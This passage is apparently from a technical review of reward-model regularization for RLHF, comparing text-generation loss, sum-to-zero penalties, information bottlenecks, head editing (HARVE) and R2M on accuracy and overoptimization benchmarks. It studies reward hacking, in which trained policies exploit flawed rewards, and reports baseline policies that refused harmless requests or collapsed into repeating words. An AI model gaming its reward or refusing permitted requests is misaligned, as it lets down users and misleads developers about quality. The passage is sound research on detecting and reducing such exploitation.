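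The assumption about the calibration policy fixes a zero point for the rewards. Without one, the objective could decrease without bound, because lowering every reward by the same amount lowers max J but leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. Ordinary reward training does not make the rewards of the chosen responses average zero. Liu, Lu and colleagues avoid the assumption by subtracting the average reward of a baseline policy inside the objective, and they arrive at the same SFT loss. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise defines the penalty as the best KL-regularized improvement over the calibration policy.

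### Where the derivation stops applying

A more serious gap appears when Yang and colleagues turn the formula into a model. In the derivation, the reward completely determines π\*. The Generalizable Reward Model replaces π\* with a language-model head that has its own weights. This head shares hidden states with the reward head, but neither head's output determines the other's. In the example with A and B, the language-model head could give A a probability of 0.88 while the reward head gave B a reward of +2. The SFT loss would be low, but a policy could still exploit the reward for B.

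The methods of Cen and colleagues and of Liu, Lu and colleagues do not have this gap, because they train one language model and define the reward by its probabilities, as DPO does. This lets Liu, Lu and colleagues prove that, if the preference data cover the responses of some comparison policy well enough, their model falls short of that policy in true reward by at most an amount proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The proof also assumes, among other conditions, that the true reward lies within the class of reward models considered, and it does not carry over to a separate reward head. The exact link between reward and policy in both methods also has a drawback, since it relies on an implicit reward, the kind that Razin and colleagues found sensitive to wording.

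Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they relax the link between reward and policy, and argue that the shared parameters still capture some of it. They also considered keeping the link and dropping the language-model head, which gives the objective

L_reward − γ E[r(x, y⁺)] + γβ E[log Z(x)]

Z(x) is hard to compute because it sums over every possible response. Sampling can only estimate it, and a few rare high-reward samples would dominate the estimate. With β = 0.1, a response with a reward of 1 counts e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much as an equally likely one with a reward of 0. Yang and colleagues instead tested a simplified version that left out Z and only encouraged high rewards for chosen responses, and it brought little or no benefit. This result is weak evidence about the adversarial idea, because log Z is the term that penalizes high rewards for other responses.

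The derivation justifies the SFT loss as a penalty on exploitable rewards when a language model's probabilities define its reward, but it only suggests that the loss is worth trying in a model with two heads. The feature-distortion argument fits the two-headed design better because it concerns the hidden states that the heads share. Still, other losses that keep the pretrained features in use might work as well as text generation on the chosen responses, so the choice has to be based on experiments.

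### Scoring a response

The language-model head is needed only during training. After that, the Generalizable Reward Model works as an ordinary scalar reward model whose backbone was trained differently. It scores a response in one forward pass through the backbone and the reward head, without generating text. The 8B version on Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, still includes the language-model head, but removing it would not change the score. The release's usage example calls the model once and keeps only the reward from its three outputs.

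## How well does text-generation regularization work?

In 2024 experiments by Yang and colleagues, adding a text-generation loss made scalar reward models more accurate on nearly every test. The gains were often larger when training data were scarce. Later groups that used the method as a baseline found smaller gains. One of them, using a setup close to the original, also saw true quality fall when it optimized against the reward.

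### Accuracy with 400,000 and 40,000 pairs

Yang and colleagues used LoRA to train reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B on either 400,000 or 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The table gives the accuracies for Gemma-2B in percent. The plain model is trained with only the Bradley-Terry loss, and the ensemble averages the rewards of three plain models with different random seeds.

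| Model | Unified-Feedback, 400K | HHH-Alignment, 400K | MT-Bench, 400K | Unified-Feedback, 40K | HHH-Alignment, 40K | MT-Bench, 40K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| Plain | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| DPO loss | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| DPO loss, no reference | 73.9 | 79.7 | 73.0 | 71.4 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
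| SFT loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

The SFT version beat the plain model in all six columns. Its largest gains are on HHH-Alignment, which is also the test where chance matters most. With little more than 200 pairs, the 6.4-point gain at 400K comes from about 14 pairs. If n is the number of pairs and the two models' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

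√(0.734 × 0.266/n + 0.798 × 0.202/n)

or about 4 points, so the gain is only about 1.6 standard errors. If the errors overlapped so that the two models disagreed on only a fifth of the pairs, the standard error would be about 3 points and the gain about 2 standard errors. The gains at other training sizes (6.8 points with 8,000 pairs and 8.4 with 40,000) make a fluke of one training run less likely, but they use the same test pairs and so don't reduce the sampling error.

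The in-distribution gains are less striking but have better statistical support, because they were measured on 8,000 pairs. With 40,000 training pairs, accuracy rose by 2.7 points, which is more than three standard errors even if the errors were independent. With 400,000, it rose by 1.1 points, which is less certain.

The SFT version clearly outperforms the ensemble only with less data. With 400K training examples, the ensemble scored slightly higher on MT-Bench (73.7% against 73.4%), and the SFT version's 3-point lead on HHH-Alignment is within the sampling error. With 40K examples, the SFT version led on all three tests, by 1.6 points on the in-distribution one.

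The backbone has to change during training, and the text-generation loss seems to improve how it changes. Preserving the original features can't explain the gains by itself, because the frozen model preserves them perfectly and yet, with 400,000 pairs, scored 7 points below the plain model on HHH-Alignment and 8 points below it in-distribution. Freezing compared best with the plain model at 8,000 pairs, but even there the frozen model scored 68.8% on HHH-Alignment and 62.2% in-distribution, against 71.9% and 69.0% for the regularized model.

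Yang and colleagues also tried replacing the chosen responses in the text-generation loss with ordinary pretraining text from web pages, scientific papers and books. With 400K training examples, this model scored 79.2% on HHH-Alignment and 74.3% on MT-Bench, about the same as the model that used chosen responses. Protecting the pretrained features would explain this result, but the adversarial derivation gives no reason to expect it, since it relies on the chosen responses to set the zero point of the reward. With 40K examples, pretraining text did worse on HHH-Alignment (74.5% against 78.7%) but almost equally well on MT-Bench (72.9% against 73.0%), so the chosen responses may add something when data are scarce.

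Performance is sensitive to the weight of the loss, α. Yang and colleagues found that both α = 0 and α = 0.1 gave worse out-of-distribution results than values in between. In their test of the ordinary SFT loss with 40,000 pairs, raising α from 0.001 to 0.005 lowered the HHH-Alignment score from 80.7% to 72.4%, a change as large as the gain from the method. They plot the effect of α on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, and if they also used those benchmarks to choose the default value, the reported gains on them are somewhat optimistic.

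### RewardBench and a larger model

RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs and gives a steadier picture. These are the average scores over its four sections, with the SFT loss and each of the two reward heads:

| Backbone | Training pairs | Plain | Ensemble of three | SFT loss, two-layer head | SFT loss, linear head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 400K | 68.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 71.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 40K | 64.5 | 65.2 | 66.8 | 69.5 |
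| Mistral-7B | 400K | 76.3 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 79.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40K | 68.2 | 69.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 |

The method's best result is a gain of about 10 points for Mistral-7B with 40,000 pairs. This gain hardly depends on the details, since the versions with the reference-free DPO loss reached 77.8% and 78.6%. With Gemma-2B and 400,000 pairs, the ensemble scores between the two SFT versions. One regularized model, Gemma-2B with a linear head and the reference-free DPO loss, did worse than the plain model when trained on 40,000 pairs (61.7% versus 64.5%).

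Much of the variation comes from the reasoning section. For Mistral-7B with 40,000 pairs, the SFT loss and linear head raised accuracy there from 57.9% to 82.5%, which accounts for about 6 of the 10 points gained in the average. Label smoothing alone reached 79.7% on the same section, while a loss that requires a wider reward difference when the chosen response is rated much higher reached only 43.6%. Modest changes to the training loss can evidently move this section's score by more than 30 points, so a gain there is weak evidence of better general judgment. However, the SFT version also gained 7 points on each of the chat and safety sections, while label smoothing lost 7 points on safety.

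Accuracy barely improved on the hard chat section, where the worse response often looks better on the surface. With 400,000 pairs, Gemma-2B rose from 38.0% to between 40.1% and 42.1%, still below the 50% that guessing would give.

Yang and colleagues also trained all the weights of Llama 3 8B Instruct on a public collection of about 700,000 pairs. This model scored 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for FsfairX, an existing scalar model with the same base model and training data. Most of the gain again came from the reasoning section, where the new model scored 92.3% and FsfairX scored 86.4%. FsfairX was trained separately, so differences in training settings could account for part of the 2.3-point overall gain. Yang and colleagues did not test models above 10 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power.

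### Accuracy in later studies

Several later papers report results for the Generalizable Reward Model, but not all of these results are new measurements. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes its RewardBench baselines from the 2024 paper. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) apparently does the same for most of its Gemma-2B figures, which match the 2024 ones to the decimal.

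Duan and colleagues do add results for a newer backbone, Gemma 2 2B, with the same training source and test sets:

| Training pairs | Model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40K | Plain | 74.5 | 84.2 | 73.3 | 75.7 |
| 40K | Ensemble | 75.1 | 84.9 | 74.3 | 77.8 |
| 40K | SFT loss | 75.8 | 85.5 | 74.2 | 77.3 |
| 400K | Plain | 76.6 | 86.4 | 75.2 | 77.5 |
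| 400K | Ensemble | 76.9 | 83.9 | 76.3 | 78.2 |
| 400K | SFT loss | 78.9 | 88.2 | 77.5 | 77.7 |

The text-generation loss helped in all eight comparisons with the plain model, so another group has reproduced the direction of the effect. But the gains were only 0.2 to 2.3 points, and the ensemble scored higher on RewardBench at both training sizes. A better backbone leaves less room for improvement, which may explain why the HHH-Alignment gain shrank from 8.4 points to 1.3 with 40,000 pairs. On three of the four tests, the gain was larger with 400,000 pairs, so these results don't support the claim that the method helps most when data are scarce.

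These results may understate the method, because Duan and colleagues were comparing it with their own and had less reason to tune it. Their method constrains the reward model's internal representation in a different way, and they also tested the two together. Across both Gemma backbones and both training sizes, the combination beat their method alone in 2 of 16 comparisons, tied in 1 and scored lower in 13, mostly by small margins. The text-generation loss therefore seems to add little when the model already has another strong regularizer.

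Duan and colleagues found that adding the SFT loss did not help on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style. A Gemma-2B model scored 57.1% with the loss and 57.3% without it. On the hard pairs, where the wrong response is longer and better formatted, it chose correctly only 32.0% of the time with the loss and 33.6% without it. A model trained on preference data that favor length and formatting learns to favor them too, and training its backbone to write the chosen responses does not obviously correct this.

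The comparison between the public 8B models is slightly more favorable to regularization on an easier part of the same benchmark. *RM-Bench* (2024), the paper that introduced the test set, includes a table with average scores of 95.85% for the regularized Llama 3 model and 95.11% for FsfairX. In that table, the regularized model was ahead by 0.4 points on the hard pairs and 1.5 on the normal ones. Both models were close to the maximum, which left little room for a larger difference.

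Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, built text-generation regularization into their own reward model and compared it with standard reward models at three sizes, with four repetitions. They describe the test-set accuracy as comparable. This agrees with the small in-distribution gain that Yang and colleagues found with plentiful data, but not with the larger gain that Yang and colleagues found with 40,000 pairs.

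### Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

Yang and colleagues tested overoptimization with the synthetic design of Gao and colleagues. Their gold model was a 7B Mistral reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback. They used it to relabel 20,000 pairs and trained the proxy reward models on those pairs. Gemma-2B generated the responses to be scored.

The best-of-n test used 1,000 held-out prompts and up to 405 responses for each (a KL divergence of about 5 nats). With Mistral-7B as the proxy, the regularized model raised the average gold score by 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the plain model. Some baselines' gold scores stopped improving or fell beyond 4 nats, or roughly 150 responses per prompt, while their proxy scores continued to rise. Ensembles did better than the plain model, especially when they used the lowest of their three rewards, but not as well as the regularized model.

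The differences were larger under PPO. Gold scores started to fall early in training for policies trained on the baseline rewards, but kept rising for the policy trained on the regularized reward. The baseline policies sometimes refused harmless requests, and one trained on the lowest reward from an ensemble ended up repeating a few words.

Yang and colleagues set the usual KL penalty to zero, which made this test harsher than normal practice. The experiment shows that the regularized reward holds up under more optimization pressure, but not how much the regularizer helps when a well-chosen KL penalty already limits the policy's drift.

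The gold model is also a lenient judge of these proxies because it comes from the same data source and shares a backbone with the 7B proxies, which makes shared errors more likely. The prompts come from that source too, so the experiments test unfamiliar responses but not unfamiliar prompts. A check with a different judge partly addresses the concern about the gold model. GPT-4o compared answers to 100 prompts from policies trained on the regularized and plain rewards. It preferred the regularized policy's answer 68 times and the plain one's 27 times with 2B reward models, and 73 and 21 times with 7B ones. Those margins are too large to be chance, though the quality of the plain-reward policy had already declined during training.

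To imitate disagreement among human annotators, Yang and colleagues also flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. Most baselines overoptimized more severely than before, but the regularized model's gold score still peaked above 1.0 under both best-of-n and PPO and declined little afterwards. Random flips are mild noise, however, because they favour no particular type of response. Annotators who consistently prefer longer answers would produce systematic errors, which a reward model could learn as easily as real preferences.

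Zhang and colleagues followed this design, with the same gold model and the same Gemma-2B policy, and got worse results. When they trained on Unified-Feedback pairs, the regularized model's gold score rose quickly under PPO and then fell, much like the plain model's. Under best-of-n, it rose slowly and levelled off. They suggest that it levelled off because the method is designed to limit exploitation of the reward but has no theoretical guarantee of keeping ranking errors small. They also report that the two losses conflict, which makes training unstable and sensitive to α. Yang and colleagues' results with different values of α make this sensitivity plausible.

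The out-of-distribution experiments trained the reward models on the 80,000-pair Skywork preference dataset and took the prompts from Unified-Feedback. With Gemma-2B reward models, the regularized model's gold score rose under PPO but fell under best-of-n as n increased. With Mistral-7B, neither the regularized nor the plain model showed clear overoptimization. The drop under best-of-n is hard to interpret because the gold model had learned the preferences in Unified-Feedback, while the proxies had learned those in the Skywork data. Some of the decline could reflect differences between the two sets of preferences. The results on Unified-Feedback pairs do not have this problem, so they give stronger grounds for doubting that the method reliably prevents overoptimization.

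Dai and colleagues measured more directly what happens as the policy drifts. They used the reward model's training data to estimate which tokens could occur at each point in a response, then sorted the responses from reinforcement learning by whether they contained any token outside that range. They paired each of these responses with one from the initial policy. Their reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs when the response from reinforcement learning stayed within the range and on 58.10% when it did not. The share of responses outside the range grew during training. We can't tell from these figures whether a plain model would have done worse, but a reward model trained with this technique can still come close to guessing on unfamiliar responses.

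Dai and colleagues also use the language-model head to detect tokens that would be unlikely in the reward model's training data. The head learns to predict the text in that data, so it gives such tokens low probabilities. Their algorithm, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), assigns these tokens a very low value, so the policy learns to avoid them. In their experiments, BSPO prevented overoptimization better than the alternatives they tried.

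Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reimplemented BSPO and got mixed results. On a summarization task, a gold model compared the trained policies' summaries with human-written ones. With Pythia 1B, BSPO won 40.4% of these comparisons and a standard variant of GRPO won 21.0%. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, BSPO won 78.3% and GRPO 66.9%. BSPO did worse than GRPO with larger models, winning 50.0% to GRPO's 63.6% with Pythia 2.8B and 63.1% to GRPO's 89.9% with Qwen2.5 3B. The BSPO figures for these two larger models come from single runs. These experiments test the whole algorithm, so they don't isolate the effect of the text-generation loss on the reward.

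### More data, better data or a newer backbone

In the 2024 experiments, adding the text-generation (SFT) loss improved accuracy on unfamiliar text more than training on ten times as many preference pairs. Gemma-2B with the SFT loss and 40,000 pairs scored 78.7% on HHH-Alignment and 73.0% on MT-Bench, while the plain model with 400,000 pairs scored 73.4% and 71.2%. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern on RewardBench, scoring 78.3% with the SFT loss and 76.3% with the extra data. The extra data helped slightly more on in-distribution text.

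Duan and colleagues' results for Gemma 2 2B are less favourable. The plain model trained on 400,000 pairs beat the regularized model trained on 40,000 by 0.2 to 1.0 points on all four tests. Regularization still helped almost as much as a tenfold increase in data, which is a good result for a method that needs no new labels.

Changing the backbone had a larger effect than either. With 40,000 pairs and no regularization, moving from Gemma-2B to Gemma 2 2B raised the score by 13.9 points on HHH-Alignment, 4.2 on MT-Bench and 11.2 on RewardBench. Each increase was larger than the one from adding the SFT loss with the default head to the older backbone. A developer who still uses an old base model would gain more by replacing it.

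Careful data selection seems to matter more than quantity. The company Skywork built its 80,000-pair dataset by filtering public preference data, and Duan and colleagues list its 8B scalar model at 93.1% on RewardBench. Yang and colleagues' 8B model, trained with a text-generation loss on almost nine times as many pairs, scored 87.0%. The data doesn't account for all of this 6.1-point gap, because the Skywork model also had a newer base model, Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 3. But the gap is well over twice the 2.3-point difference between the regularized model and FsfairX.

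According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), an updated 8B version of the Generalizable Reward Model ranked 20th on RewardBench in September 2025, a 3B version ranked 23rd, and a 2B version ranked 40th. Skywork's 8B model ranked 11th, and ArmoRM, a well-known 8B reward model, ranked 24th. The smaller versions did well for their size, but rank depends on the base model and training data as well as the loss.

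A developer could use both better data and a text-generation loss, but the comparisons with and without the loss use at most about 700,000 pairs, far fewer than the curated collection used to train Skywork-Reward-V2, a 2025 series of reward models. With Gemma 2 2B, the loss still helped as the data grew from 40,000 to 400,000 pairs, but that range is too small to predict what would happen with millions.

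## Can the hidden states be constrained in other ways?

The text-generation loss acts on the last hidden state only indirectly, so several groups have tried to constrain that state or the reward head more directly. Their methods add little computation and need no language-model head. They most clearly reduce particular weaknesses, such as a preference for long or polished responses, and there is less evidence that they help on unfamiliar text in general.

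### Centring the rewards on zero

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, attribute overoptimization to variation in the norm, or length, of the hidden-state vector. Without a bias term, the reward is

r = w · h = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the head's weights and the hidden state. Suppose w is (1, 0). A response with hidden state (3, 4) has a norm of 5 and a reward of 3. A response with hidden state (6, 8) points in the same direction but has a norm of 10 and a reward of 6, so the Bradley-Terry model gives it a 95% chance of being the better one. If norms vary on unfamiliar text for reasons unrelated to quality, the rewards vary too.

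The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as w · (h⁺ − h⁻) grows. In the four small models that Hong and colleagues examined, the norm of w stayed close to its initial value of 1, so the growth had to come from the hidden states. The distance between h⁺ and h⁻ increased during training and became more variable.

This does not establish that the norm is the main problem. In their plot for Llama 3.2 3B, the norms on the training and test sets all lie between about 90.75 and 92.75. At a fixed angle, a 2% difference in norm changes the reward by only 2%, so larger differences in reward must come mostly from direction. Results with other losses are also mixed. A loss that pushes the two rewards further apart did worse than the plain one, as Hong and colleagues predicted. But a loss that divides the difference by √(r⁺² + r⁻²), which removes the benefit of larger rewards, did worse than both. It may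 be too restrictive, since the scaled difference cannot exceed √2, which caps the model's confidence at about 80%.

Their own method, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds a penalty on the average reward in each training batch:

L = L_reward + λ · (mean reward in the batch)²

Differentiating the formula shows that the penalty gives every response in the batch the same push, which depends only on the batch mean. Hong and colleagues instead describe it as pulling in extreme rewards, each in proportion to its size. A pair with rewards of 10 and −10 has a mean of zero and incurs no penalty, while a pair with rewards of 3 and 1 incurs a penalty of 4. The penalty therefore constrains the average of the rewards, which the Bradley-Terry loss ignores, and doesn't limit the difference between two responses.

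Over random batches of N pairs, the penalty averages

(overall mean reward)² + Var(m) / N

where m is the mean reward of a pair. The second term discourages the model from giving some prompts higher rewards than others, but it is weak because N was 128. Rewards recorded during reinforcement learning fit this reading. The average reward from a plain 8B model ranged from about −11 to −5, and that from a regularized one from about −1 to 1.

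To test the effect on unfamiliar text, Hong and colleagues used ArmoRM as the gold model and trained on 51,200 pairs of UltraFeedback responses. They tested on new prompts, on responses from four new language models, and on both together. The percentages here are converted from their rank correlations and give the share of pairs ordered correctly. With a Qwen2.5 3B backbone, the plain model scored 85.3% on new prompts and 79.4% when the responses also came from new models. The regularized model scored 86.0% and 80.5%. Across four backbones, the gain with both new prompts and new response models ranged from almost zero to 1.2 points, so the penalty recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost when the response models changed.

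The results on RM-Bench show a trade-off. Hong and colleagues trained 8B models on Skywork's 80,000 pairs and compared them with Skywork's own model, which used the same data and base model. Accuracies are in percent.

| λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Skywork's model) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
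| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

On easy pairs, unlike hard ones, the correct response has the more elaborate style. A model that relies less on style will therefore gain accuracy on hard pairs and lose it on easy ones, as this model did. It did not become better overall at telling correct responses from incorrect ones. The change may still be worthwhile, because RM-Bench reports that accuracy on hard pairs was the best predictor of how well a trained policy performs, while accuracy on easy pairs had almost no predictive value.

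Hong and colleagues then trained a Qwen2.5 1.5B policy with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. With the 3B reward models, the gold score levelled off in the second half of training under the plain reward but kept rising under the regularized one. With the 8B models, the regularized reward cut the average answer length from 2,180 to 1,337 and raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 8.41% to 9.02%. Hong and colleagues call this a 7% gain, but the difference is 0.6 percentage points, or about five of the 805 prompts, so the shorter answers are the stronger result.

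RLOO cancels any reward level that all responses to a prompt share, so the penalty can't help the policy just by shifting that level. It must also change how the reward model learns differences between responses. One clue is the effective rank of the hidden states, roughly the number of directions they use. It was 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench for Skywork's model, compared with 33.5 and 33.6 for the regularized model. The regularized model evidently represents the two datasets more similarly than Skywork's does, though this measurement alone does not explain its behaviour.

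The penalty uses rewards that training already computes and adds no computation to scoring, but its benefit may not carry over to every setting. *BaseReward* (2025) tested a similar zero-centring penalty on a reward model for images and text, with weights up to 0.1, and left it out of the final configuration.

### Limiting the information in the hidden state

An information bottleneck limits how much information about the prompt and response the reward can depend on. *InfoRM* (2024) introduced this approach to reward modelling, and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) developed it further. A small encoder turns the hidden state into a latent vector z, and a decoder turns z into the reward.

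The objective has two terms. One rewards z for predicting which response people prefer, and the other charges it for what else it retains about the text. Neither quantity of information is easy to compute, so the usual variational method replaces them with bounds that a network can train on. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each coordinate of z and draws the coordinate at random from that normal distribution. The loss is then

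L = L_reward + β · Σ ½(μ² + s² − 1 − log s²)

where the sum runs over the coordinates of z for both responses. Each summand is the KL divergence between the coordinate's distribution and a standard normal one. If the encoder gives a coordinate a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every response, the coordinate is pure noise and costs nothing. A coordinate with μ = 2 and s = 0.1 identifies the response much more precisely and costs 3.8 nats. With a larger β, the encoder can afford fewer precise coordinates, so it should keep those that reduce the preference loss most.

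The encoder is meant to discard details such as incidental wording or formatting. But training also encourages it to keep anything that helps predict the labels, including length if annotators favoured longer responses. The method is therefore better suited to removing accidental patterns in a small dataset than to removing a consistent bias in the labels.

Other restrictions on the representation can weaken the link between reward and length. Duan and colleagues represent each response by a sparse set of non-negative factors and treat those factors as uncertain. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, their method reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.488 to 0.123. In a linear fit, length would then account for 1.5% of the variation in reward instead of 24%.

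The latent vector can also reveal when a policy has begun to exploit the reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* compares each new response with responses from the policy before reinforcement learning. It uses the Mahalanobis distance

D = √((z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m))

where m and S are the mean and covariance of the earlier responses' latent vectors. This distance takes account of how much each coordinate normally varies. A shift of 1 counts as ten standard deviations in a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.1, but as half of one where the standard deviation is 2.

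In the 2025 study, responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward had much larger distances. They formed a group separate from both the earlier responses and the normal responses that followed reinforcement learning. A growing share of distant responses during training could therefore be a warning sign of exploitation. However, the distance measures only how unusual a response is, so a policy that learned something new and useful could also trigger the warning. The evidence also depends on GPT-4's ability to recognize exploitation.

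The bottleneck adds little computation beyond the small encoder and decoder, and computing the distance requires only a sample of earlier responses as a reference.

### Editing the reward head after training

Developers may discover a weakness only once a reward model is in use. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo et al., 2026) corrects such weaknesses by changing only the weights of the reward head, without further training.

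They first built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs, each with a sound response and a flawed one. For 784 of these pairs, two attorneys prepared questions on law, policy and compliance with sound answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to include a single flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat, while keeping the length and structure about the same. The other pairs come from an existing benchmark. Eight public scalar models scored the sound response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, but their accuracy was much lower on some types of flaw. When the flaw was missing caveats, the 3B version of the Generalizable Reward Model scored the sound answer higher only 21.4% of the time.

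For each model, HARVE targets the three or four professional flaws that it handles worst. It takes the example pairs in which the model preferred the flawed response, subtracts the sound response's hidden state from the flawed one's, and averages the differences. This gives one direction per flaw. If P is the projection onto the space that these directions span, the new head is

w_new = w − αPw

where α sets the strength of the edit. A single pair shows what happens. Let w = (2, 1), with hidden state (1, 0) for the sound response and (0.8, 0.6) for the flawed one. The rewards are 2.0 and 2.2, so the model prefers the flawed response. An edit with α = 1 changes the head to (2.1, 0.7) and gives both responses 2.1. With α = 1.25 the head becomes (2.125, 0.625), and the sound response wins by 2.125 to 2.075.

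More generally, the edit multiplies the flawed responses' average lead in the example pairs by 1 − α. Setting α to 1 removes the head's sensitivity to the flaw and produces a tie on average, while a larger α reverses the preference. Liu, Bo and colleagues chose values from 1.1 to 2.5 for all eight models, so the edited models penalize features they previously over-rewarded. This could be a mistake where those features are appropriate, such as when a plain answer without caveats is best.

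The edit used only about 20 example pairs per flaw but raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by 15 to 36 points. The average gain is 24 points in the results table but 21.1 in the text. These gains are far larger than the sampling error. Fine-tuning on the same pairs mixed with ordinary preference data gave smaller gains for every model. Accuracy on the untargeted flaws rose for five models and fell by up to 1.9 points for three.

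The effect on the 3B Generalizable Reward Model was among the largest. These are its accuracies in percent, with RM-Bench restricted to hard pairs:

| Model | Targeted flaws | Other flaws | RM-Bench average | Chat | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.5 | 84.8 | 53.0 | 31.8 | 26.2 | 36.2 |
| Edited | 82.9 | 84.4 | 56.6 | 64.3 | 47.1 | 28.9 |

The large gains on chat and code suggest that the flaws in legal answers share features with misleading style elsewhere. Liu, Bo and colleagues found that the directions they removed partly overlap with one that separates long, elaborate responses from short ones. But removing that style direction alone did not help on average, so HARVE corrects more than a preference for length.

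The RM-Bench results are less secure than those on the targeted flaws. Liu, Bo and colleagues took RM-Bench performance into account when they chose α, so it is not an independent test. They also evaluated only the hard pairs, so a loss on easy pairs may have offset any gain, as it did with sum-to-zero regularization. And they did not train a policy against an edited model. Such a policy might find flaws that the examples don't cover.

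HARVE takes little compute to apply and adds none to scoring, but it requires access to the hidden states, a linear head, and matched examples of each flaw.

### Giving the reward model access to the policy

The methods so far try to keep a fixed reward model reliable on new text. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces R2M, which lets the reward model change with the policy by feeding it the policy's hidden states. Penalties based on ensemble disagreement also respond to unfamiliar text, but by lowering its reward.

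R2M builds on Huang and colleagues' observation that responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states in the policy's deeper layers than responses with different labels. The more similar two responses' hidden states were, the closer the rewards an existing reward model gave them.

When the policy writes a response, R2M keeps its last-layer hidden states at every position. The reward model reads the prompt and response as usual and computes its own last hidden state, H. A cross-attention layer then uses H to decide how much weight each of the policy's hidden states should get, and combines them into a new vector Ĥ. The reward head reads a mixture of the two:

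H_final = ωH + (1 − ω)Ĥ

The weight ω starts at 1 and falls during training to a set minimum, so the reward model relies on its original features until the new layer has learned something useful. After each policy update, R2M trains the cross-attention layer and the head, and leaves the backbone frozen.

That training uses no new human labels. From each group of responses to a prompt, R2M takes the response with the highest reward as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected. It combines the Bradley-Terry loss on these pairs with a second loss, which Huang and colleagues include to widen the differences between rewards within a group. The second loss first divides the rewards by their standard deviation, so scaling all the differences equally would not change it. It instead encourages a pattern in which one or a few responses stand out from the rest.

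When the reward model's own scores are used as labels, a policy response that the model overrates becomes a "chosen" example, and the update may reinforce the error. The results do not show this happening on ordinary responses. On UltraFeedback test pairs, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% after training alongside a Qwen2.5 3B policy, and to 78.6% with a Llama 3 8B policy. That test does not cover the unusual responses that a heavily optimized policy might produce.

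Policies trained with R2M also did better. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the Llama 3 8B policy under RLOO.

| Reward model | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Original, frozen | 28.4 |
| Further trained on UltraFeedback before reinforcement learning | 30.5 |
| Only the head updated during reinforcement learning | 31.0 |
| R2M | 34.5 |
| R2M without training the new layer | 24.4 |
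| R2M with random noise in place of the policy's hidden states | 25.4 |

The gain over the frozen model was 6.1 points, compared with a sampling error of roughly 2 points. With the smaller Qwen policy, the gain was 2.9 points, which is less certain. In a summarization task, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%, whereas updating only the head lowered it to 66.9%.

The noise experiment indicates that the policy's hidden states carry useful information, but it does not show that R2M works by tracking changes in the policy. Any capable language model's hidden states might help a reward model judge a response. Testing R2M with hidden states from the original policy, frozen before reinforcement learning, would separate the two explanations, but none of these comparisons does so. The higher rewards that Huang and colleagues recorded during training are not independent evidence either, because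 R2M changes the reward model that assigns them.

R2M adds little computation, since the policy computes its hidden states anyway and most of the reward model stays frozen. But it ties the reward model to one policy, and the reward for the same response can change as that policy trains. When the two models run on different machines, they also have to exchange hidden states. Huang and colleagues propose putting a copy of the cross-attention layer next to the policy, so only one vector per response travels in each direction.

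*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also updates the reward model during training, but without giving it the policy's hidden states. After each epoch of PPO, it adapts the reward model from the original labelled data to the policy's latest responses. In its experiments, this made the policy's true reward improve faster than with a fixed reward model.

### How the methods compare with text-generation regularization

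The four main methods leave different parts of the reward model free to change, and they need different resources.

| Method | What it constrains | When it acts | What it needs besides preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-to-zero regularization | Average reward, and norms only indirectly | Reward training | Nothing |
| InfoRM | Information that reaches the reward | Reward training | An encoder and decoder |
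| HARVE | Direction of the head | After reward training | Matched examples of each flaw |
| R2M | The backbone, which stays frozen | Reinforcement learning | The policy's hidden states |

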